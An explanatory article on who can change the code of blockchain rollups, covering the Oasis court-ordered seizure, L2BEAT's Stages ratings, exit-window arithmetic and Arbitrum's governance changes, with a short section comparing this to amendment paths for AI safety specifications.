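# Grading how much unilateral upgrade power remains in automated systems: rollup maturity ratings and AI safety specifications

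## Background: code that enforces rules, and people who can still change it

Some computer systems apply their rules without a person approving each decision. An application on a blockchain, for example, releases a deposit as soon as the conditions in its code are met. Often, though, a few people can still replace or reconfigure that code. This ability is called upgrade power, and public ratings now grade how much of it remains in rollups, a family of blockchain networks. In February 2023, the operators of Oasis, an application on the Ethereum blockchain, changed its code and used it to take about $225 million of assets from a thief's account. The High Court of England and Wales had ordered the seizure.

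### The Oasis case

In February 2022 unknown hackers stole 120,000 wrapped ether, then worth about $320 million, from Wormhole, a blockchain bridge. A bridge holds an asset on one blockchain and issues a "wrapped" token that stands in for it on another. The hackers issued wrapped tokens without depositing anything and redeemed them for ether that other people had deposited. According to *High Court orders ethical crypto hack* (2024), a law blog's account of the case, a Cayman Islands company called Tai Mo Shan replaced the missing ether within a day and received the legal rights to the stolen assets in return. The US Securities and Exchange Commission describes Tai Mo Shan as a wholly owned subsidiary of Jump Crypto Holdings, part of the Jump trading group that had bought Wormhole's developers.

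The hackers resurfaced in January 2023 and put the money into Oasis, where users lock up collateral in "vaults" and borrow DAI, a token that tracks the dollar, against it. Nine minutes after opening the larger vault, they switched on a stop-loss, a service that sells collateral automatically if prices fall. The stop-loss needs permission to act on the vault, so switching it on gave an Oasis contract, the AutomationBot, control over the vault. Whatever address a registry listed as the executor could trigger the AutomationBot, which ran whatever code the registry listed. The registry's owner was a 4-of-12 multisig, an account that can act once any four of its twelve keys have signed.

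On 16 February, by Oasis's account, a group of friendly hackers told the company that it could reach the stolen assets. On 21 February the High Court ordered Oazo Apps, the company behind Oasis, to take "all necessary steps as soon as reasonably practicable" to seize them and move them to an address whose key Tai Mo Shan's lawyers controlled. The court published no judgment at the time. What followed is visible on the blockchain, and the analyst Smith, in *Jump Executes Counter Exploit Against Wormhole Exploiter*, and the security firm BlockSec (2023) both reconstructed it:

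1. Four existing signers approved the addition of an outside address, which Smith labels the Sender, to the multisig. It remained a signer for 1 hour and 53 minutes.
2. The multisig moved to set the registry's delay to zero. Oasis had built in a 30-minute wait before any change took effect, but the people who had to wait could also abolish the waiting. The abolition was itself subject to the delay, so they filed it first and completed it in a later transaction.
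3. In that later transaction they swapped two entries in the registry. One pointed to the contract that closes a vault, the other to the contract that reports a vault's condition. They also listed the multisig as the AutomationBot's executor.
4. The multisig told the AutomationBot to close the hackers' vault. The substitute code opened a new vault, shifted 120,695 units of staked ether and $76 million of debt into it, and gave it to the multisig. The AutomationBot then ran its usual check that the closure had gone correctly, and the substitute reporting contract supplied the answer that let it pass.
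5. They restored the original entries and the delay.

So the hackers had between half an hour and two hours to notice anything, and all they could have noticed was that the delay was about to disappear.

The Sender's identity is still partly a matter of inference. Smith inferred that it was Jump, because a wallet linked to Jump later sent the Sender 80 million DAI to pay off the loans. In a statement reproduced in Blockworks' *Jump Crypto Just Counter-Exploited the Wormhole Hacker for $140 Million* (2023), Oasis referred only to "a court authorised third party". Public accounts give the addresses of the four signers who let the Sender in, but not their names.

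Oasis called the route a "previously unknown vulnerability" in the administrators' access. BlockSec disagreed, and its reading fits the transaction record better, because every step used a power that the designers had deliberately given to the registry's owner. An auditor looking for bugs could have passed the whole system, since the weakness is visible only if one asks who may change the code and how quickly. Oasis seems to have accepted this, since its chief executive, Chris Bradbury, told The Defiant that the business would collapse if the company kept its ability to move users' crypto without their approval.

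The court provided more notice than the code had. In July 2024 the judge in *Tai Mo Shan Limited v Oazo Apps Limited* (Pelling, 2024) released the assets to the claimant but, "with some hesitation", delayed the transfer by three days because the hackers had received only three days' notice of the application for judgment. Nobody came forward. The claimant's lawyers, Kobre & Kim (2024), valued the recovered tokens at more than $400 million.

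### How a rollup works, and where its upgrade power sits

Ethereum is slow and expensive because every computer in the network reruns every transaction. A rollup is a second blockchain that reduces this load by executing transactions itself and posting its data and results to Ethereum. The rollup is called a layer 2 (L2), and Ethereum is the layer 1 (L1). Users' deposits stay on L1 in contracts, which are programs stored on the chain.

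Suppose Ana deposits 10 ether in the rollup's L1 contract and then pays Ben 4 of them on L2. The operator periodically posts a state root, a short cryptographic fingerprint of every balance on the rollup. Ben can withdraw his 4 ether on L1 by proving that his withdrawal is included in a state root the contract has accepted. Anyone who can get a false state root accepted can therefore empty the contract by posting the state root of a ledger that assigns them all the funds.

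The proof system, the code on L1 that determines whether a claimed result is correct, exists to stop this. There are two kinds. With fraud proofs, the contract accepts a result provisionally, and challengers have a period of at least seven days under L2BEAT's current rules to show that it is wrong. One honest challenger is enough. With validity proofs, the operator must attach a cryptographic proof that the new state follows from the old one, and the contract rejects any result that lacks one. An operator might also keep the ledger correct but ignore Ben's request. The usual remedy is a forced transaction, which Ben submits through L1 and the operator must include.

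All of this holds only as long as the L1 code stays the same. By default, nobody can edit a contract on Ethereum, but the standard workaround is a proxy. Users always call a contract at one fixed address, which forwards each call to a second contract containing the logic. To upgrade the system, its owner points the proxy to a different contract. In Blockworks' *Wormhole Counter-exploit Forces Scrutiny of Multisigs in DeFi*, the investor Joe Coll compares a proxy to a router. White points out in *The Oasis "counter-hack" and the centralization of defi* that no team writes bug-free code every time, and that without proxies each repair means persuading all users to move to a new contract. The developers of Uniswap, a large exchange, accept this inconvenience, publishing every version separately and leaving the old ones running.

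In a rollup, an owner who can replace the proof system can install one that accepts any state root, so the proofs constrain the operator but not the owner. Oasis used the same kind of power against one thief's deposits, but in a rollup everyone's deposits are at stake.

Projects limit upgrade power mostly with multisigs and timelocks. A multisig protects against one lost key or one rogue employee, but against much less if all the signers work for the same firm, which White thought likely at Oasis. For this reason, some rollups have a security council, a multisig with members from several organisations. A timelock is a contract that delays an approved change so that users can inspect it and leave if they dislike it. Users depend on the exit window, which is the delay minus the time it takes to leave. A timelock gives them very little protection if the people it is meant to restrain can set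 the delay to zero, as at Oasis.

When the Oasis signers acted, small multisigs could also upgrade the contracts of the big rollups. White put the value held on Arbitrum at $1.89 billion and on Optimism at $913 million. Optimism's developers stated in their documentation that several anonymous individuals managed a multisig that could upgrade the core contracts without delay.

### Where the Stages came from

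In November 2022, three months before the Oasis seizure, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin raised the problem in *Proposed milestones for rollups taking off training wheels* (Buterin, 2022). Nearly every rollup had launched with what he called training wheels, some multisig that could force an outcome in case the code had bugs. Teams had a motive to keep quiet about it and talk about the trustless future instead. Buterin suggested sorting rollups into three stages by how heavily they relied on training wheels, so that users could see how far they were trusting a group of people rather than code, and teams would have something to aim at. He said a project should drop its training wheels only when it was ready.

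L2BEAT, an independent site that tracks rollups, took up the idea but at first proposed replacing the stages with letter grades from A to C, with pluses and minuses, in its *Rollup maturity ranking proposal*. A commenter with the username smartcontracts objected that users would take a better grade to mean a safer rollup. In his example, Rollup A has a working proof system, but somebody holds keys that can replace it instantly. Rollup B has no proof system yet and relies instead on a community multisig, with a security council and an upgrade delay. The draft would have ranked A above B, though B is probably safer for money. L2BEAT's team replied that they meant to grade maturity, not security, and conceded that they could probably not eliminate the misreading.

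In June 2023 they released the Stages, with Buterin's numbers but without the letters. Each stage also has requirements for data, software and proofs, but the stages differ most in their rules on changing the code. The table compares Buterin's first version of those rules with the current ones in L2BEAT's *The Stages Framework*.

| Stage | In short | Upgrade rule as first proposed (November 2022) | Upgrade rule now |
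| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | A few operators are in control | No limit | No limit |
| 1 | Code is in control, but a security council can override it | A 6-of-8 or stricter multisig may override the proof system; any upgrade route with a lower threshold needs a delay of at least 7 days, or longer if the fraud-proof process takes longer | A council of at least 8 members with a 75% threshold may act at once; upgrades by anyone else must leave users an exit window of at least 7 days |
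| 2 | Code is in control | At least 30 days' delay for every upgrade; people may step in only for undeniable bugs | At least 30 days for users to exit before any unwanted upgrade, including one that token holders vote for; immediate action only on bugs that the chain itself can detect |

The wording changed from the delay on the contract to the time users have to exit, which is a stricter test. Giving fewer people power over the code does not mean it has fewer mistakes. L2BEAT's *Stages Framework*, a longer explainer, warns that a developer can easily deploy a very unsafe Stage 2 rollup, perhaps with an experimental proof system or contracts without a proper audit.

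Oasis was not a rollup, so it never had a stage, but by the table's criteria it would clearly have been Stage 0. Its threshold was four keys of twelve, or a third, while Stage 1 requires three quarters. L2BEAT counts several keys held by one organisation as one member, so if White was right about who held them, the twelve signers would count as one. The delay was half an hour and could be removed. Under the Stage 2 rule, however, the hackers would have had a month to pay off their loans and leave, and Tai Mo Shan would probably have recovered nothing from Oasis. The stages grade how much power people retain over the code, not whether they would use it well, and a high grade prevents good uses of that power as well as bad ones.

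### Rules for AI systems that somebody must be able to amend

A similar question arises, at least on paper, for AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers of high-stakes AI systems back their safety claims with something closer to a proof than to a record of passed tests. The scheme has three parts. A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect the world, including what is uncertain. A safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a certificate, which others can check, that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. For an AI system that runs a power grid, the world model would describe the lines, the generators and the spread of possible demand. The specification might cap the yearly probability of a blackout,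 and the verifier would have to show that the system stays under the cap. The verifier's role is roughly that of the proof system in a rollup, and its certificate is only as good as the specification and world model behind it.

If several parties, perhaps companies and governments, agree on such a specification, they will need a way to change it. The drafters will have missed some hazard, set the cap in the wrong place, or relied on a world model that stops fitting once the grid fills up with batteries. A verifier does not catch these errors and will keep issuing valid certificates for compliance with a bad rule. Rollup developers face the same dilemma. When a reader asked Buterin what would happen under his scheme if someone found a critical bug and the upgrade delay blocked the repair, he answered, "Then we're screwed, and that is a risk that we have to take." His reason was that any majority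 able to repair the code quickly can also attack it quickly. People may not accept the same risk for a power grid, so an agreed AI safety specification will presumably keep some amendment path, meaning a way to change it, with its own approvers, threshold and delay.

Amendment capture occurs when one party gains enough control over that route to change the agreed rules in its own favour. It can do this without breaking any rule, for example by gathering enough of the approvers' votes, by shortening the notice period and then using the short notice, or by leaving the text of the specification alone and altering the world model that gives the text its meaning. The verifier would still report compliance, much as the AutomationBot's check passed after the signers had replaced the contract it consulted. Grading rollups by who can change the code, and on what notice, is an established practice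 that has used published criteria for several years. Grading the amendment paths of AI safety specifications in this way is only a proposal, and the most important parts of the rollup test, above all the user's freedom to leave before a change takes effect, quite possibly have no good counterpart there.

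## Finding out who can change the code

A rollup usually has more than one contract on L1. Ishmaev, Anceaume and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical Risk Analysis of L2 Rollups*, count 16 contracts on Ethereum for Optimism, and proxies add more. Before grading a rollup, a rater has to work out which of its contracts could cost users their deposits, which accounts have power over those contracts, and who holds the keys to those accounts.

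### Which powers count

The rater starts with the contract that holds the deposits and follows every address it relies on, then every address that those contracts rely on. At Oasis this search would have led from a user's vault to the AutomationBot, then to the registry, and then to a multisig that needed four signatures.

An upgrade administrator can point a proxy to new code, but an account can also have a lot of power without being able to replace any contract. In its notes on the rollup Arbitrum, L2BEAT describes the settings that the rollup contract stores with each new state root. They include a hash (a short fingerprint) of the program that defines correct execution, the stake that a participant must put up, the address of the contract that settles challenges, and the length of the challenge period. Whoever can change the hash can redefine what counts as correct, and whoever can change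 the stake could set it so high that honest challengers cannot afford to object. Arbitrum partly limits the damage by using the previously stored program hash in disputes, so a new program does not apply to older results.

Pausers belong on the list too. Arbitrum's functions for posting and confirming state roots work only while the rollup is not paused, and users cannot withdraw against an unconfirmed state root. Transaction filterers, the accounts that decide whose transactions may enter, also belong on the list. To force a transaction on Arbitrum, Ben sends a message to an inbox contract on L1, waits (usually 24 hours), and then calls a second function that puts the message into the rollup's official sequence. The inbox has an optional allow list. If somebody switches it on and Ben is not on it, he can no longer force a transaction through when the operator ignores him, even though the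 proof system still works.

### One rollup's permissions, and a change to them

Shape is a small rollup built on Optimism's software, with about $1 million on it in late October 2026. For each of its contracts, L2BEAT names the administrator and the account that is "ultimately" behind it. The administrator of the contract that takes deposits and releases withdrawals is another contract, which has no keys of its own. Its owner is a multisig that L2BEAT labels Alchemy Multisig 1, presumably after Alchemy, a company that runs rollups for other firms. The main powers over Shape are these:

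| Account | Signatures needed | What it can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alchemy Multisig 1 | 3 of 8 | Replace nine contracts with no delay, including those that hold deposits and start disputes; challenge or delete state roots |
| Owner of Optimism's shared settings | 2 of 2 (both members are multisigs) | Replace, with no delay, the contract that contains the pause switch |
| Optimism Foundation multisig | 5 of 7 | Pause withdrawals |
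| Optimism Security Council | 10 of 13 | Pause withdrawals |
| Optimism's deputy pauser | 1 key | Pause withdrawals, and nothing else |
| Owner of Shape's configuration | 1 key | Change the operator's address and the fee settings |
| Proposer | 1 key | Post state roots |

The thresholds are misleading on their own. A change through the 2-of-2 account takes fifteen signatures, because its members are the foundation's multisig and the security council. The pause switch's official guardian is a 1-of-1 multisig whose only member is the thirteen-key council, but a module attached to the guardian lets the deputy pauser act with one key. The damage is limited because a pause lapses after three months unless renewed. A rater therefore needs to record what each account can do as well as how many signatures it requires.

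Another module creates a dormant upgrade path. It removes council members who have been inactive for more than three months, and if fewer than eight remain, the foundation's multisig takes over the council's account. Five signers could then give both approvals the 2-of-2 requires. A rater who lists only the powers that accounts have today would miss this path.

L2BEAT also logs changes to these settings. The entry for 16 September 2026 shows the threshold for Alchemy Multisig 1 falling from 5 to 3. According to a note in the entry, the same change applies to two other rollups, World Chain and Settlus. L2BEAT gives no reason for the change. Three careless or dishonest keyholders can now approve an upgrade, which used to take five, and blocking one requires six of the eight to refuse, up from four.

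On 25 September the same multisig used its power to upgrade Optimism's software. The upgrade replaced several contracts, including the one that runs the deciding step of a dispute. L2BEAT's entry, dated a week later on 2 October, is marked high severity, lists 177 changes and links to comparisons of the old and new code. When a rollup has no upgrade delay, even careful monitoring can only record an upgrade after it happens.

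The blockchain identifies signers only by address, so linking addresses to people depends on what the signers disclose. When L2BEAT logs that a signer of the Optimism Foundation's multisig has "rotated", the entry shows only that one address replaced another. The new address could belong to a new person or to the same person with a new key. Salehi, Clark and Mannan (2022) warn in *Not so immutable* that several keys may belong to one entity, in which case the multisig could be "security theatre". This is why L2BEAT counts an organisation's keys as one member. If all eight keys of Alchemy Multisig 1 belong to Alchemy, then for rating purposes one party controls Shape's code, and the drop from five required signatures to three changed only how many Alchemy employees have to agree.

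### The easiest path sets the grade

Shape's page lists a respectable security council, but L2BEAT still gives Shape's exit window as "None" because three other keyholders can replace the code immediately without the council's signatures.

The Stages follow the same logic. Stage 1 requires a seven-day exit window on every upgrade path open to anyone other than a proper council, so one such path without the window keeps the whole rollup at Stage 0, however good the other paths are. In effect, the rater grades each upgrade path separately and takes the lowest grade. The rollup's other features can lower that grade but cannot raise it.

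Harbour, an invented rollup, has $200 million of deposits and two upgrade paths. On the first, a security council can replace any contract immediately if seven of its nine keys sign. On the second, three engineers at the company that built Harbour share a multisig that can only change the address of the verifier, the contract that checks validity proofs. The change needs two signatures and has no delay.

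Harbour is at Stage 0 because two of the engineers, or a thief with two of their keys, could point the rollup to a verifier that approves everything, post a state root that gives them every balance, and withdraw the $200 million. The council meets the Stage 1 requirements, with nine members and a 78% threshold, but an attacker could bypass it, so a larger council wouldn't change the rating. Averaging the two paths would make no sense, because an attacker would use the weaker one.

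Now suppose the company puts the second path behind a ten-day timelock. If leaving Harbour takes two days, users have eight days to start leaving, and that path passes. The grade then depends on who holds the council's keys. If the company holds three of the nine, the council has only seven members, one fewer than L2BEAT's minimum of eight. The company and four other members can supply the seven signatures needed, so 71% of members can approve a decision, which is below the required 75%. The company can also block any decision alone, because the other six keys cannot supply seven signatures. Harbour therefore stays at Stage 0, even though the code of the council's contract is unchanged.

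It is not always this clear which path is easiest. A path with two signers and a month's delay is easier for a thief who can wait, provided that nobody is watching, while a path with nine signers and no delay is easier for a coalition. L2BEAT sets a separate condition for each kind of path, so it doesn't have to rank them. One path can also change another, as when the Oasis signers removed their own delay. A rater should therefore count the power to change a delay, a threshold or a list of signers as a separate upgrade path.

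The rule also hides some changes, because a minimum does not respond to changes outside the weakest path and may not respond much to changes on it. The grade did not show the September change to Shape's multisig from 5-of-8 to 3-of-8. The multisig failed the council test before the change and still fails it, with no exit window in either case, so its Stage stayed the same.

### Programs known only by their hash

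Knowing who can change the code is of limited use if outsiders can't tell what they changed. Both kinds of proof system identify programs by their hashes. Arbitrum's contract stores a hash of the program that replays disputed transactions, and Shape's contract stores a hash that World Chain, Boba Network, Swellchain and Arena-Z also use. With validity proofs, the verifier contract stores a similar fingerprint, often a verification key, that determines which program the proofs are about.

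A new hash shows that the code changed but not how. Correcting a typo in a message and adding a rule that gives every deposit to one account both replace the old hash with an unrelated string of the same length. If users see only the new hash during a thirty-day timelock, they cannot judge whether to leave, so cautious users would have to leave at every upgrade.

To fix this, developers publish the source code along with exact build instructions. Anyone can then build the program, check that its hash matches the one on Ethereum, and read the differences between the old source and the new. The build has to be reproducible, meaning that the same source gives exactly the same result on any machine. Otherwise an honest program would fail to match just as a dishonest one would, and the check couldn't tell them apart.

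L2BEAT's *New Stage 1 requirements for L2 proving systems*, an announcement from early 2026, turns this into a condition of the grade. It has four parts:

1. **No trusted setup that L2BEAT rates red.** Some validity proofs depend on secret numbers that participants generate at the start and are supposed to destroy. Anyone who kept them could forge proofs. Facet V1, Zircuit and Loopring fail this test.
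2. **Published source code for the prover**, the software that produces the proofs, so that users can take over if the operator's prover goes down. L2BEAT believes that every project already complies. It exempts projects that can count on proving their own blocks, for instance because the honest minority that Stage 1 assumes on a security council does the proving.
3. **Reproducible verifiers.** A project must publish the source of every verifier on L1, with working instructions for regenerating the contracts and their keys. Matter Labs has a tool for this and Polygon a guide. Lighter would fail, because the source of one of its verifiers, the "desert verifier", is not public.
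4. **Reproducible programs.** The same applies to the programs whose execution the proofs cover, and to the starting state of a fraud-proof program. L2BEAT cites Optimism's software as a good example.

It is unclear whether these conditions are in force. L2BEAT wrote that they "will become" part of Stage 1 but gave no date, so a Stage 1 label alone does not show that a project meets them.

The trusted-setup condition covers a power that a map of permissions cannot show. Someone who kept the secret numbers from the setup could get a false state root accepted without signing an upgrade or changing a setting, and no account on the blockchain would identify them. The rater therefore has to examine how the project conducted its setup.

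### How common instant upgrades are

The best-known figure, 86%, comes from Ishmaev and colleagues, who downloaded L2BEAT's data on 129 projects in July 2025 and counted the projects in each of its risk categories. In 111 projects (86.0%), the contracts were instantly upgradable, so users had no time to leave before an unwanted regular upgrade. In 65 (50.4%), withdrawals would freeze if the approved proposers failed. In 17 (13.2%), users had no way to get transactions included if the operator was down or censoring them.

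The researchers counted L2BEAT's labels and did not inspect the contracts themselves, so any mistake by L2BEAT carries over into the percentages. The labels are also partly editorial, since L2BEAT's configuration files store verdicts such as "warning" and "bad" next to the descriptions, and its staff revise the wording. The sample includes L2BEAT's "Other" category as well as its recognised rollups. Shape is in "Other" today because too few outsiders can challenge its state roots. Each project counts once regardless of size, so the figure does not mean that 86% of deposits are exposed. The figure also groups together different holders of the upgrade power, since a single key and a 3-of-8 multisig can both leave users without an exit window. With those limits, the 86% is good evidence that instant upgrades were normal in mid-2025.

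Evidence that they lead to losses on rollups is much thinner. Ishmaev and colleagues also compiled 32 incidents at 22 projects between June 2022 and August 2025. Nineteen were disruptions of the sequencer, the part of the operator that orders transactions. Six were withdrawal or bridge problems, four were exploits or security flaws, and three were failures of censorship resistance. No category covers hostile upgrades. One of the four security cases, at the rollup Scroll in May 2025, ended with an emergency upgrade by the security council, so the power to upgrade quickly helped with the repair. The researchers call the missing exit windows a latent hazard but still give them high priority, because users could not escape a malicious upgrade. That is a fair argument about how severe such an upgrade would be, but three years of incident reports, which the researchers admit may be incomplete,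 cannot establish how likely one is.

Outside rollups, the hazard is less hypothetical. *The Dark Side of Upgrades* (2025) analyses 37 upgrade-related attacks on smart contracts, seven involving more than $10 million and two involving more than $100 million. Such weaknesses tend to surface in mature contracts that have already attracted users and money. Salehi and colleagues describe an attack on Bent Finance, a lending service whose upgrades were controlled by one key. Whoever used that key, an outsider or an insider, installed code that moved $12 million in tokens to the attacker's account, then upgraded again to a clean version. After that, the contract's current code would have looked harmless, and only its upgrade history revealed the theft.

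Two older studies looked at upgradeable contracts in general. Salehi and colleagues replayed every Ethereum transaction from September 2020 to July 2021 and found 1.4 million proxies, which are contracts that forward a user's call unaltered to code at another address. Many were copies (the marketplace OpenSea gives each user one), and they reduced to about 13,000 distinct systems. In 8,225 of these, somebody could change the address to which calls went. The researchers traced who controlled the 7,470 that used the ordinary proxy design. A single key controlled 3,558 of them (48%), and a recognisable multisig controlled 988 (13%). The remaining 2,924 were under token-holder votes or something the researchers could not classify, including multisigs of unfamiliar design, so the true multisig share is higher than 13%.

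*Proxy Hunting* (Bodell, Meisami and Duan, 2023) identifies upgradeable contracts from source code instead of transactions. The researchers' tool scanned 861,657 contracts on eight blockchains and identified 8,815 upgradeable proxies, or 1.02%, which together with related contracts held more than $3 billion in September 2022. In a test on 994 contracts whose type the researchers had confirmed by hand, it found 812 of the 825 upgradeable ones and raised no false alarms. This method misses contracts whose developers never published the source, but it can find contracts that nobody has used yet, which a transaction scan misses. The study did not measure who held the upgrade keys.

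The 1% figure is a poor measure of how much of Ethereum can change. Broader scans find far more proxies, though a proxy is not upgradeable if nobody can change its target address. *An Empirical Study of Proxy Smart Contracts at the Ethereum Ecosystem Scale* counts about 2 million proxies from compiled code. *Uncovering Hidden Proxy Smart Contracts for Finding Collision Vulnerabilities in Ethereum* (2025) classes 54.2% of more than 36 million contracts as proxies, which would be over 19 million. This tenfold gap suggests that the two scans count different things, so percentages from different studies should not be treated as a trend.

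Proxy scans also miss other ways of changing a system. One is to destroy a contract and put new code at the same address, but Salehi and colleagues cite an earlier count of only 41 contracts that did so between March 2019 and July 2021. The more serious omission is parameter changes, which Salehi and colleagues excluded because they are too common to sort. Yet on a rollup, one parameter can be the hash of the program that defines a correct result.

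Scans of single contracts also miss a risk on rollups, which Salehi and colleagues pointed out in 2022. An application on a rollup may have no proxy, administrator or adjustable settings, so every scan would class it as permanent. But the rollup's contracts on Ethereum determine which of the application's results count. Anyone who can upgrade those contracts can in effect change every application on the rollup, including those whose developers deliberately gave up the power to change them.

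## Exit windows: the notice left after subtracting the time it takes to leave

A timelock helps a rollup's users only if they can get their money out before the change takes effect. How long they have to decide depends on two waits on the way out:

exit window = upgrade delay − (longest wait for a forced transaction + longest wait for the withdrawal)

The subtraction assumes a hostile operator, because whoever pushes through a bad upgrade may also run the rollup. A cooperative operator might include Ben's withdrawal request within seconds, but he can't count on that, so the formula uses the time the slow route through L1 takes.

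If an optimistic rollup, which relies on fraud proofs, has a ten-day timelock on L1, and users need up to 12 hours to force a transaction and another seven days for the withdrawal's challenge period, they have two and a half days to react. With validity proofs that settle within a few hours, the same timelock would leave them more than nine days. L2BEAT's thresholds are seven days for Stage 1 and thirty for Stage 2, so only the rollup with validity proofs would meet the Stage 1 threshold, and neither would meet the Stage 2 threshold.

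The exit window can also be negative, in which case even a user who reacts at once is too late. *Towards a Formal Foundation for Blockchain ZK Rollups* (Chaliasos, Firsov and Livshits, 2024) discusses the exchange dYdX, where three of five keyholders could change the code after a 48-hour delay. It points out that the delay would help users only if forced withdrawals took effect within it.

### Forced transactions

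The formula needs a maximum wait for forced transactions. L2BEAT's *Stages edge cases* gives 12 hours for the OP stack, Optimism's software for building rollups, and 24 hours for Orbit, Arbitrum's equivalent. *Protecting L3 chains from L2 censorship*, by Arbitrum's researchers, explains the long wait. The operator has usually already promised users an order of transactions, and forcing another one in typically changes that order. A day gives an honest operator ample time to include the transaction voluntarily.

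Some rollups have no clear maximum forced-transaction delay. On Taiko, in the worst case, the operator must process only one forced transaction every 255 batches, so a user's wait depends on how many others are ahead in the queue. L2BEAT has raised the idea of an upper limit, perhaps seven days, but has not set one. If a rollup's only upgrade path runs through a security council, no exit window applies, and the grade does not reflect the forced-transaction delay.

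Operators with upgrade power can also block forced transactions. In 2024, after hackers exploited an application on Blast, a rollup holding more than $3 billion, Blast's operators replaced the L1 contract that accepts forced transactions with a version that refused three addresses. They were trying to stop a thief, but they could have used the same power against any user without notice. A forced transaction protects users only if they can submit it before anyone can replace the contract that receives it.

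### The Arbitrum case

A DAO governs Arbitrum One. Holders of the ARB token vote on upgrades and elect a twelve-member security council. In 2023 the council's members acted through two multisigs. Nine signatures could upgrade the rollup immediately, while seven could schedule an upgrade that took effect after delays of three, seven and three days.

On 7 December 2023 L2BEAT tightened its rules for security councils. Arbitrum's second multisig required seven of twelve signatures, or 58%, below the new 75% minimum, so L2BEAT now treated it as an ordinary multisig whose upgrades needed a seven-day exit window. Its upgrades had a thirteen-day delay, but Arbitrum DAO's *Constitutional AIP* (2024), a proposal that L2BEAT wrote and token holders voted on, put the exit window at two days after subtracting the time needed to leave. On that basis Arbitrum belonged at Stage 0, but L2BEAT let it keep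 Stage 1 on the promise of a timely fix.

The gap between thirteen days and two comes from the route an upgrade takes. The upgrade waits three days in a timelock on L2, then travels to L1 as a message. This takes about seven days because every message from L2 to L1 has to wait out the challenge period. It then waits three more days in a timelock on L1. A user's withdrawal is also a message from L2 to L1 and has to wait out the same challenge period, so the middle seven days give users no extra time to leave. The two timelocks add up to six days, or five after subtracting the day a forced transaction can take.

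Whether the three days on L1 count depends on who can post state roots. A withdrawal's challenge period begins only when somebody posts a state root that includes it, and on Arbitrum only approved parties could normally do so. If they posted a root containing the upgrade message and then stopped, a user whose withdrawal came an hour later would have to wait until the rules let outsiders post, and by then the upgrade would have taken effect. To be safe, a user had to get the withdrawal onto L2 within the first three days, before the upgrade message left L2. Subtracting one day for the forced transaction leaves two days.

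The basic options in L2BEAT's proposal were to lengthen the L2 timelock, the L1 timelock, or both. Extending the L2 timelock from three days to eight would have made the exit window seven days (8 − 1 = 7). Extending the L1 timelock would have helped little, because an attacker can drag out disputes over state roots. Even under BoLD, the dispute system Arbitrum was planning, the challenge period could last up to 16 days. An upgrade could clear the challenge period first and leave later withdrawals stuck in it.

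The other remedy was to raise the lower threshold from seven signatures to nine. The nine-signature multisig could in principle cancel a bad upgrade scheduled by the seven-signature one, but both had the same members. If seven people backed an upgrade, only five remained to oppose it, which was too few to cancel it, so Arbitrum's code depended on seven people.

Token holders preferred the higher threshold. In the off-chain vote of January 2024, recorded on the page of L2BEAT's *Constitutional AIP*, 83.8% of the voting power went to raising the threshold alone, 14.9% to raising it and lengthening the delay, and 0.4% to lengthening the delay alone. The Uniswap-Arbitrum Delegate Program, which voted with the majority, called the higher threshold the simplest way to neutralise the second multisig and thought the delay needed more discussion. Ease of implementation can't fully explain the preference,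 since participants in the DAO's forum thread on the proposal considered all the options equally trivial to carry out. The binding vote passed in June 2024, with 188.6 million votes in favour and about 77,000 against.

This fixed the grade but gave users no more notice. The L2 timelock still ran for three days, so anyone who disliked an upgrade passed by token holders still had two days to leave. In October 2024, the DAO separately approved a second *Constitutional AIP* that extended the timelock from three days to eight. This added five days to every contract upgrade but not to treasury spending. krst and Sinkas, L2BEAT's governance team, supported the change partly because it would also give the council longer to stop a malicious proposal. A long delay can therefore protect even users who never leave, as long as someone with a veto is reviewing the proposals.

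The window has since grown again without any change to the timelocks. L2BEAT's pages show the effect of letting anyone post state roots:

| Rollup and period | Timelock on L2 | Timelock on L1 | Who may post state roots | Exit window |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arbitrum One, early 2024 | 3 days | 3 days | Approved parties; others only after long inactivity | 2 days |
| Arbitrum One, after the 2024 extension | 8 days | 3 days | Approved parties; others after 12 days 17 hours of inactivity | 7 days |
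| Arbitrum Nova, October 2026 | 8 days | 3 days | Approved parties; others after 28 days of inactivity | 7 days |
| Arbitrum One, October 2026 | 8 days | 3 days | Anyone who can put up the stake | 10 days |

The L1 timelock counts only in the last row, giving 8 + 3 − 1 = 10 days. A user who sends a forced transaction on day 10 is on L2 by day 11. If somebody promptly posts a state root that includes the withdrawal, it clears the challenge period of 6 days 8 hours eight hours into day 17. The upgrade can take effect at that same moment, so a user who starts on day 10 has no slack. L2BEAT's *Arbitrum Nova* page lists only seven days for that sister chain, which has the same timelocks and governance.

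L2BEAT's *Arbitrum One* page, which warns that parts of it may be outdated, lists the ten-day exit window and a second one of "None" for the security council's emergency path. To reach Stage 2, Arbitrum would need 31 days of timelocks by the same arithmetic, and the council would have to give up nearly all of its power to act immediately.

### The challenge period: five days instead of seven

The seven-day challenge period and the seven-day exit window have unrelated justifications. The challenge period gives an honest challenger time to get a fraud proof onto Ethereum even while someone tries to keep it off. On 30 April 2026, L2BEAT lowered the minimum challenge period for Stage 1 from seven days to five and left Stage 2 at seven. An older version of the Stages criteria, with a changelog ending in August 2025, still lists seven days for Stage 1.

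According to L2BEAT's *Stage 1 update*, the old figure was a defence against an attacker who controls a majority of Ethereum's validators, the computers that agree on its blocks. Such a majority can exclude any transaction. It cannot take ether from an ordinary account, because moving it out requires the owner's signature, but on an optimistic rollup it could exclude the fraud proof and let a false state root empty the deposits. The community's remedy is to abandon the attackers' version of the chain and continue without them. L2BEAT allows about six days to detect the attack, agree on a replacement and switch to it, plus a day for the dispute.

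L2BEAT decided that this was too much to ask at Stage 1, where users already accept the more likely danger of a council that can upgrade the contracts immediately. That left two weaker kinds of attack. In the first, the attacker bribes block builders to leave out the fraud proof, and has to outbid the challenger's fee in every block. Ethereum produces a block every 12 seconds, or 7,200 a day, so a budget of $100 billion spread over a day comes to about $14 million per block. A challenger offering more than that can expect to get in within a day. In the second, the attacker disrupts the network to keep transactions from reaching block builders. Buterin had suggested an upper bound of 12 hours for this, based on the worst failures in Ethereum's history, both in 2016. L2BEAT multiplied that by eight to get four days, then added the one day for bribery to get five.

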